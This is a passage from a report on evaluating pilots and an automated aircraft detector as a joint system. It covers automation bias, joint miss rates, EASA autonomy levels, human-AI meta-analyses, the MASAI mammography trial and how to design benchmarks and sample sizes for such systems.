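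Better displays could help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on three other language models' judgements. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rule-based detector could check the network in a similar way by flagging disagreements, but it would not flag aircraft that both miss.

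### Rare alarms and false alarms

In the medical experiments, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of the relevant cases. The aircraft detector fails much less often. If one in every 200 demands involves an aircraft, a pilot encounters about 1.8 aircraft an hour, and the detector misses one roughly every 28 hours. On nearly all other occasions, looking out only confirms the display. A pilot's vigilance could easily decline as a result, which would raise a. Experiments with frequent errors don't measure this effect, because participants who keep seeing mistakes have a reason to stay alert.

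False alarms can cause the opposite problem. In the 10,000-demand trial, 71% of the network's warnings were correct. At the coast, gulls would raise false alarms from 20 to about 69, and only 42% of warnings would be correct. Suppose pilots respond by ignoring one warning in ten, and then overlook 10% of the aircraft those warnings were about. Then b is 1%, the value that nearly doubled the joint miss rate above, even though the detector finds as many aircraft as before.

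Moving the detector's threshold can't solve both problems, because it only trades misses against false alarms.

### Metrics for the joint system

An evaluator needs several numbers, because the joint miss rate doesn't show what caused the misses.

| Metric | Definition | For the aircraft detector |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | Dangerous events that the human and machine together fail to handle, divided by all such events | Aircraft that the pilot fails to notice in time |
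| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong outputs that the human follows, divided by all wrong outputs | Overlooking an aircraft after "clear", or turning after a false alarm |
| Rejection of right advice | Correct outputs that the human disregards, divided by all correct outputs | Ignoring a correct warning |
| Takeover time | Time from an alert to effective action by the human | Seconds from the warning to the start of a turn |
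| Workload | Time, number of cases or effort that the work demands | Time spent looking at the display, and pilots' own ratings |
| Gain over the better of the two | Joint performance minus that of the human or machine alone, whichever is higher | Useful only if false alarms count as well as misses |

A human who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove over-reliance. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI output and the final decision, so that an evaluator can count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. A pilot's first decision is difficult to record, because asking "do you see anything?" would prompt a search, but the evaluator can instead compare pilots who have the detector with pilots who don't. Suppose a simulator shows both groups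 the same 200 aircraft that the detector misses. Pilots with the detector overlook 100 of them, and pilots without it overlook 65. The detector's silence then accounts for about 35 of the 100 misses. A better display or more training might prevent those, while preventing the other 65 probably requires another sensor.

The evaluator should report the share of responses that come too late, as well as the average takeover time. Suppose a pilot has only 19 seconds left after the detector's warning. If half of all pilots start to turn within 8 seconds but 5% take longer than 19, the median is well under the limit, but b is still at least 5%.

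Workload is worth measuring because time saved on easy cases can go to difficult ones. But a lighter workload is not always an improvement, since a person with little to do may stop paying attention.

Because the detector rarely misses, *a* is hard to estimate. In 1,000 encounters, the detector misses 20 aircraft. If pilots overlook 10 of those, the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 27% to 73%, so with *b* at zero the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. Staging more misses would narrow the interval, but the pilots might notice and trust the detector less than they would in service.

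### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Two meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments, have compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. They express differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

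The earlier analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The results depended on the task and on who was stronger:

| Kind of experiment | Pair compared with the better of the two |
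|---|---|
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 |

Two tasks in one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

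The comparison with the better of the two is slightly too strict, since the higher score in a small experiment is often partly luck. The successor study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same pattern in newer systems. It used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the results. It included only experiments with generative AI, and the October 2026 version covers 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

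The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The AI agents may have missed papers or misread statistics, and the human checks covered 30 papers at each stage. Pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect.

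In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report a trial with 50 physicians. Giving physicians access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources.

The aircraft detector seems to belong with the less successful pairs, because its task has two fixed options and it misses fewer aircraft than the pilot. However, the detector can't fly the aeroplane, so it can't replace the pilot. Vaccaro and colleagues accept comparing the pair with the human alone where safety or law rules out full automation. Whatever the averages in other fields, a pilot who takes every warning seriously can't miss more aircraft than the detector does. Doing so also leads to more false alarms, so the evaluator has to count both false alarms and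 missed aircraft.

### A joint system in routine use

The MASAI trial tested radiologists and AI together in ordinary breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

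| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI. The estimated ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its target but did not show a reduction. It took about 106,000 participants to observe roughly 175 interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

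MASAI is stronger evidence for its procedure than any test of the model alone, because the outcomes include the effects of how the radiologists used the AI's output. It had no group with AI alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists and AI together did better than the better of the two would have done alone. Its results also come from one division of work between them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A mammogram with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Hiding the AI's result prevents over-reliance during the first reading, but the arrangement can't help with cancers that are hard for everyone to see, and it requires time for discussion that pilots would not have.

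### What EASA's levels ask of the human

EASA's 2024 concept paper splits each of Levels 1 to 3 into two parts, according to what the system does and how much authority the user keeps. The last column of the table applies the levels to the invented detector and some possible extensions.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Aircraft detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information with no link to decisions | Not applicable | Sorts recordings after landing |
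| 1A | Helps the user gather or interpret information | Full | Displays "traffic" |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between actions | Full | Recommends a left or right turn |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Starts the turn, which the pilot can cancel |
| 2B | Shares decisions and reallocates tasks as conditions change | Partial | Avoids traffic while the pilot handles other tasks |
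| 3A | Decides and acts, with a user who can override it after an alert | Limited | Flies a drone that a remote operator oversees |
| 3B | Decides and acts without a user | None | Flies a drone that nobody oversees |

At Level 1, the pilot has to notice the output, judge it and act. At Level 2A, the pilot must be able to check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B, the pilot and the system must also keep a common picture of the situation while working on different tasks. EASA tells developers to choose the higher level when in doubt. The classification depends on the system's full capability, so it doesn't drop when a pilot takes over during a flight.

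Level 3A requires less human attention but offers less protection. If the remote operator looks only after an alert, the operator will miss every aircraft that the detector misses, because no alert comes. Then a is 100% and the joint miss rate is at least 2%, compared with 1% for the pilot who still catches half of those aircraft. A separate monitor could raise some of the missing alerts, but the operator alone cannot catch silent failures.

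The levels set out what the user is able and allowed to do, which may differ from what people manage in practice. In its September 2026 paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An authority could test this by requiring measured values of a and b for the level the developer claims.

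### Whether a more accurate component can make the joint system worse

A more accurate detector can, at least in principle, make the pilot and detector together less reliable. Suppose an older detector misses 5% of aircraft. Pilots know its weaknesses and keep looking out, so they overlook only 15% of the aircraft it misses, and the joint miss rate is 0.75%. A new version misses only 2%, but pilots come to rely on it and overlook half of the aircraft it misses, so the joint miss rate rises to 1%.

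If pilots act on every warning, the new version makes the joint system worse only when a grows by a larger factor than m shrinks. In this example, the break-even value of a is 37.5%. The joint miss rate also can't exceed the detector's own, which is 2% for the new version, so the risk arises only where people had been catching most of the old version's misses.

Averages across experiments suggest the opposite. In *AutoAnalysis*, people improved more with AI, compared with working alone, when the AI was stronger than they were, and the 2024 analysis found the same. However, these results compare experiments with different tasks and people, so they don't show what happens when the same people receive a better version of the same component.

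In the trial with 44 physicians, if the second group also scored 84.9% on the three cases with correct advice, it must have scored about 62% on the three with errors. If those physicians relied on the advice just as much but only 10% of it was wrong, their average would be about 83%, compared with 73% when half was wrong. More accurate advice therefore helps as long as reliance stays the same. The pessimistic argument depends on reliance growing with accuracy, and these trials didn't vary accuracy over a long enough period to test that.

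The comparison of mammography models shows how an upgrade might fail to help, since the newer version improved only on cancers that radiologists already found. It doesn't show that the upgrade did harm, because the researchers scored old images and did not observe how radiologists responded to the new version. A direct test would randomly assign pilots to the 5% detector or the 2% detector, let them fly with it until they formed habits, and then compare the joint miss rates.

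This possibility affects the approval of updates. The two conditions in the aircraft detector's change control plan, on misses and on haze, cover only the detector. An authority that wanted to protect the joint miss rate would also repeat the tests with pilots after a large improvement to the detector, even if the new version had passed all its accuracy tests.

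## Why benchmarks for safety-critical human-machine systems are hard to build

An experiment that gave some pilots the older detector and others the newer one would show which works better for those pilots. But an authority would need a benchmark to compare products from several developers over many years. Researchers have built many benchmarks for models alone. Messina and colleagues found studies that measured how well teams of people and robots worked, but no benchmarks for such teams.

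### Four demands on a benchmark

A benchmark that supports a reliability claim has to represent the intended use, give about the same result each time, treat all systems equally and stay unknown to those it tests. Testing the aircraft detector alone on hidden recordings comes close to meeting all four requirements, but they are much harder to meet when a pilot is part of the system.

| Demand | Detector alone | Detector with a pilot |
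|---|---|---|
| Represent the use | Record flights across the operational design domain | Also reproduce the pilot's workload, habits and long periods without traffic |
| Repeat | Replay the same video | The same pilot remembers the first run, and another pilot may react differently |
| Compare fairly | Run every version on the same recordings | Find groups of pilots with equal skill and equal practice on their version |
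| Stay unknown | Keep the recordings from the developers | Also keep the traffic from the pilots, who know they are taking part in a test |

The demands for realism and reproducibility also conflict, and Avrin explains that LNE's methods come mainly from trying to balance the two. An outdoor experiment never repeats exactly, because clouds move and tides change how far a camera can see under water. LNE therefore sets limits on the conditions that affect performance and plans what to do if the weather exceeds them. It also tests competing systems close together in time, for example within one or two days.

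### Testbeds, simulators and datasets

Avrin ranks three kinds of test environment on seven properties. In the table, 1 is the best rank and 3 the worst.

| Property | Physical testbed | Simulator | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scenarios | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Realism | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Producing new data | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Letting the system's actions affect what happens next | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Repeatability | 3 | 1 | 1 |
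| Cost of each test | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Resistance to going out of date | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The fourth property matters most for a pilot and a detector, because a recording can't respond when the pilot turns. A dataset can therefore test whether pilots notice an aircraft in a video, but not whether they avoid it. Testing avoidance requires test flights or simulators. Test flights are more realistic, but simulator runs are easier to repeat.

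These ranks are general judgements, and a simulator may be more realistic for the human than for the machine. Real cockpit controls and radio calls may keep a pilot as busy as a real flight would, while the simulator's artificial glare causes errors in the network that real glare would not. The evaluator can avoid this problem by finding which aircraft the detector misses in real recordings, then scripting its output so that the simulated display stays at "clear" in similar encounters.

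Messina and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off when they compared eight NIST and LNE evaluation campaigns with 36 AI benchmarks. The campaigns were closer to real life, but the benchmarks more often had automated scoring and exactly reproducible results. Eight campaigns are too few to show how general the trade-off is.

Test length is another difficulty. Avrin argues that an AI system can behave so irregularly that evaluators can infer little from a few test points about its behavior between them, so they need a wide range of scenarios. By contrast, he considers a driving test of less than an hour enough for a human. Evaluators can run copies of an AI system in parallel. A joint system needs as many scenarios as the machine alone, but each person can face only a few of them.

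Rare errors are hard to measure even in people. A driving test shows that someone can drive, but not how often they will overlook a cyclist. An evaluator who wants to know whether pilots miss 1% or 2% of aircraft needs to observe many encounters, however regular human behaviour is.

### Danger that nobody can stage

The detector's hazard analysis assumed one collision course in 10,000 flight hours. Waiting for such events would take too long, and no evaluator could responsibly put an unwarned pilot on a real collision course. A second aircraft could pass at a safe distance instead, but this makes the test easier because the aircraft then drifts across the windscreen and attracts attention.

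Pilots in a simulator are not in danger, but they still expect something to happen. In normal flying, a pilot encounters about 1.8 aircraft an hour. If an evaluator shows 20 an hour to save time, the pilots may be unusually attentive. If the evaluator keeps the normal rate, the most informative event, an aircraft that the detector misses, will rarely occur. If the detector misses 2% of aircraft, about two thirds of pilots would go through 20 encounters without a miss (0.98²⁰ = 67%).

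The evaluator can stage a missed detection, but pilots who notice it may trust the detector less afterward, so each pilot may provide only one observation of how people respond to an unexpected silent failure. The evaluator also has to keep pilots from describing the scenario to colleagues who haven't taken part yet.

Pilots also adapt to their particular detector in more useful ways. After some months, pilots using the network may know that it performs poorly over snow, and those using the hand-written rules may watch for aircraft that cross the frame quickly. A test on the first day would not measure this knowledge or any decline in vigilance. If one group has used its detector for a year and the other for an hour, the comparison partly measures familiarity.

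Qualified people are also scarce and expensive. Most of the clinical experiments described earlier had between 20 and 72 participants. That was enough to detect the large effects of wrong advice, but a safety benchmark may need to detect a difference of one percentage point.

### Records that outsiders cannot use

Organisations often keep incident reports confidential, partly so that staff will admit mistakes, which makes it harder for evaluators to study real events instead of staging them. Clients may also want to keep evaluations private. Avrin lists several of LNE's projects only as "confidential", including one on recognising aircraft movements in radar data.

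Even published records may not give a failure rate. Messina and colleagues cite 130 crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems, which companies reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and mid-May 2022. The regulator did not require the companies to report how many vehicles they had or how far the vehicles had driven. The rate would be 13 crashes per million miles if the vehicles had driven 10 million miles in total, but 1.3 if they had driven 100 million.

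Accident records also leave out the occasions when a human corrected the machine. Suppose an archive contains ten close calls in which both the detector and the pilot missed another aircraft. If pilots noticed ten other aircraft that the detector missed, they overlooked half of its misses. If they noticed 990 others, they overlooked only 1%. The archive would be the same in both cases, because nobody files a report about an aircraft that the pilot saw in time.

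### How many pilots a comparison needs

Suppose the joint miss rate is 2% with one detector and 1% with another. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference in a test at the usual 5% significance level. The number of encounters needed with each detector is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. For 2% and 1%, n is about 2,300.

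This formula assumes that encounters are independent. But some pilots scan the sky well and others badly, so two encounters with the same pilot tend to have similar results. If each pilot sees k encounters and the correlation between their results is ρ, the evaluator has to multiply n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 20 encounters per pilot and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 6,700 encounters, or 335 pilots.

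| Encounters per pilot | Pilots needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 2,300 |
| 5 | About 650 |
| 20 | About 335 |
| 100 | About 250 |

The evaluator needs at least 230 pilots per group, however many encounters each pilot sees, because additional encounters give more information only about the same pilots.

At the normal rate of traffic, 20 encounters take about 11 hours, so the two groups together would spend about 7,400 hours in the simulator. One simulator used eight hours a day would need about 930 days, whereas LNE treats one or two days as simultaneous. The evaluator can keep the comparison fair by testing pilots from both groups every week, but the developers may have replaced both detectors by the time testing ends.

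The correlation of 0.1 is a fairly pessimistic assumption. With an average miss rate of 2%, it implies that pilots' individual miss rates have a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, so a few pilots would account for many of the misses. With a correlation of 0.02, about 160 pilots per group would be enough. A small preliminary study could give a rough estimate of the correlation before the evaluator commits to the full test.

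Having every pilot fly with both detectors would further reduce the number of pilots needed. If differences between pilots affect both results equally, they cancel out, and about 104 pilots are enough in total, each with 20 encounters per detector. But habits formed with the first detector may carry over to the second. Having half the pilots start with each detector balances this effect but doesn't remove it. The design is also poorly suited to studying over-reliance, which may take months to develop.

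### Problems with benchmarks for models alone

A benchmark for joint systems could also have the same faults as existing AI benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise such benchmarks, and sorts the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, narrow scope, commercial pressure, gaming and unforeseen risks. Several of its examples concern the four demands above.

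Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but had actually learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%. A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis, so the model performed best on the cases where doctors least needed its help. Eriksson and colleagues also describe a comparison of medical benchmarks with clinicians' needs, which found no benchmarks for the tasks that clinicians most urgently wanted help with.

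Repeatability was often poor too. Of 24 leading benchmarks for language models, only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. Tests should also be unknown to the model, but developers reported on the overlap between training and test data for only nine of 30 models.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that quantitative benchmarks, used alone or as the main evidence, can't currently provide the assurance that policymakers want. They work at the European Commission, which the AI Act requires to encourage benchmarks, but they write in their own names. They see less need for standard metrics than for a standard way to judge whether a benchmark can be trusted for a particular use.

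The review shows which problems occur but not how common they are, because it started from well-cited critical papers, followed the citations and left out papers that only proposed new benchmarks. Much of the criticism also concerns language models. Still, the conclusion applies at least as strongly to safety-critical work with people, since one of the faults the review lists is that most tests don't include humans.

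### Lessons from medicine and transport

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from fields with a longer history of safety testing: metrics should reflect performance in real use, evaluators should keep refining them, and testing needs well-funded institutions. The paper cites a finding that less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 accounted for how people interact with the system.

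Medicine illustrates the first lesson. Reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, and led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Car safety illustrates the second. Attention shifted from drivers' mistakes to how well a car protects its occupants in a crash and, later in Europe, to how well it protects pedestrians and cyclists.

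Comparisons with medicine and crash testing have limits for joint human-machine systems. Unlike a patient reporting chest pain, a pilot can't report an aircraft they never saw. A crash test can use a dummy in place of a driver, but no dummy reproduces how a pilot's attention drifts after 20 quiet hours.

Refining a test also makes it harder to compare results over time. If an authority introduces harder traffic in 2028, a detector's earlier scores aren't directly comparable with new ones. The authority can keep a frozen copy of the detector and run it on the new test, but it can't do the same for the pilots, because their skills and expectations will have changed.

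### NIST's tests for robots and their operators

The closest existing benchmarks for human-machine systems may be NIST's tests for remote-controlled robots that search dangerous places. In the search tasks in ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities*, an operator steers a robot through a course and inspects objects along the way. The course is cheap and easy to build, so different laboratories can run the same test. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) requires the operator to work out of sight of the course, as in a real emergency, and to repeat each test to establish reliability.

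According to NIST, users, developers and test administrators have equal representation when they agree on standard test methods for robots. Robot competitions help refine the test equipment, and exercises at emergency responders' training sites help validate it. ASTM (2022) reports that responders and soldiers use the standards to choose robots, set expectations for deployment and train operators.

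Unlike LNE, NIST reveals the task in advance. The operator follows a script, and NIST explains that the tests "are not intended to surprise anybody". This is reasonable for steering a robot over rubble, because knowing the task doesn't replace the skill, and the tests are also meant for practice. It would not work for the aircraft detector, where the main concern is what pilots do when they don't expect traffic. A remote operator also controls the robot throughout, so these tests provide little evidence about people who mostly watch a machine work.

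In an introduction to NIST's test methods, Jacoff (2022) writes that mission success equals the robot's capabilities plus the operator's proficiency. This is presumably a slogan, but it shows what a benchmark would need in order to score the two separately. Suppose two operators, each trained on a different robot, search for 20 hidden objects with both robots:

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
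| Operator A | 18 found | 12 found |
| Operator B | 12 found | 18 found |

Both robots average 15 objects found, and so do both operators. Adding a robot score to an operator score would therefore predict the same result for all four combinations, although the familiar pairs find 50% more objects than the unfamiliar ones. A buyer would need to know how much training the operators had on each robot. ASTM similarly notes that the design of the controls may affect how well an operator can move the robot and carry out inspections.

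### Simulator and reader studies

Researchers in aviation and driving use simulators to stage failures without hurting anyone. Every participant can face the same failure at the same moment, and the simulator records when each one brakes or turns. These studies can show that one display works better than another under the same conditions. Their absolute results are harder to use because each laboratory chooses its own scenarios. Suppose half of all drivers need more than six seconds to take over from an automated car. With the same drivers and car, a laboratory that gives them seven seconds will report mostly successes, while one that gives them five will report mostly failures.

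In a medical reader study, doctors assess a fixed set of past cases, often both with and without AI. The cases are real, nobody is at risk, and later tests can establish the correct diagnosis. Every doctor can read the same images, so an evaluator can repeat the study in another hospital.

The mix of cases in a reader study is usually artificial. The Swedish MASAI trial's results for standard screening imply about 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a set with 25 cancers would need about 3,700 mammograms. Researchers therefore add cancers, which may make readers more suspicious than they are in normal practice. MASAI avoided this by testing radiologists in routine screening, but it needed almost 106,000 women.

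An equivalent of the reader study would be hard to run with pilots. Short clips would not respond to their actions, and asking whether they see an aircraft would prompt them to search for one.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure in human-robot teams. NIST staff helped to organise a workshop in 2020 that aimed to establish benchmarks and baselines. *Workshop Report* (Bagchi, Marvel and colleagues, 2021) describes the shortage of consistent test methods and metrics as a key barrier to effective teams. One speaker, Rob Semmens of the Naval Postgraduate School, had studied people and robots playing capture the flag together. Of several measures of communication and robot efficiency, only the robots' involvement in attacks predicted the outcome in all four games. Four games are very few, but the result is a reason to be wary of scoring a team by how much its members communicate.

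### Shared protocols instead of shared test sets

If nobody can reuse the same surprise, laboratories could share the method of creating it. A shared protocol would fix the definitions, the amount of training and the way of counting misses, while each laboratory would create new traffic. Pilots and developers could read the whole protocol without learning when an aircraft will appear. For the aircraft detector, the division might look like this:

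| The same in every laboratory | New in every test |
|---|---|
| Definition of a joint miss, including the time limit | Routes and weather within stated ranges |
| Pilots' minimum experience and hours of practice with the detector | The pilots themselves |
| Average number of aircraft per hour | Types of aircraft and the times when they appear |
| One silent failure per pilot | The moment of that failure |
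| Scoring rules and report format | – |

A general protocol of this kind is in preparation. IEEE, a professional body that publishes engineering standards, started a study group on measuring human-robot interaction in 2021. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Design of Human Subjects Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (P3108) is meant to provide a basic method for designing experiments, including how to choose volunteers and document surveys. The workshop *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* describes the available expertise as fragmented and often overlooked. In May 2026, Bagchi (2026), in *Call for Reviewers*, was still looking for people to check the draft of P3108, which she expected to be 65 to 70 pages long and planned to submit for publication that year.

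Such a document can make studies easier to repeat and combine, but it doesn't make their scores comparable, because one laboratory's traffic may be harder to see than another's. To help account for this, each laboratory could also test pilots without a detector. Suppose the joint miss rate is 1.0% in the first laboratory and 1.5% in the second, while unaided pilots miss 10% and 20%. The joint miss rate is then 10% of the unaided rate in the first laboratory and 7.5% in the second, so the second detector may be better despite its higher joint miss rate. This comparison assumes that harder traffic raises both rates in proportion. If it doesn't, the laboratories could give another group of pilots the same frozen reference detector and compare each new product with that.

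A protocol can reduce the number of pilots it needs by measuring the machine and the human response separately. Suppose a detector misses 4% of aircraft in a hazy region, and an authority wants to compare two displays for it. Pilots overlook half of the missed aircraft with the first display and a quarter with the second. If pilots act on every warning, the pilot and detector together miss 2% of aircraft with the first display and 1% with the second. Comparing those two rates directly takes about 2,300 independent encounters per display. If the evaluator instead shows each pilot one aircraft that the detector misses without warning, distinguishing a half from a quarter takes about 55 pilots per display. The evaluator can measure the detector's own miss rate on a large set of hidden recordings, without any pilots.

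The saving depends on two conditions. The staged failures have to be as hard to see as the real ones, so the evaluator should copy them from recordings in which the detector missed an aircraft. The evaluator also has to test separately how pilots respond to correct warnings, because ignored warnings add to the joint miss rate.

Shared protocols can thus replace shared test sets for the human part of the evaluation, while hidden recordings remain useful for testing the machine. Laboratories would still need an independent evaluator, since a developer testing its own product could choose easy traffic within the permitted ranges. An authority could also repeat the staged failure with different pilots who have flown with the detector for six months, because a test with newcomers can't measure the effect of long experience on pilots' lookout.
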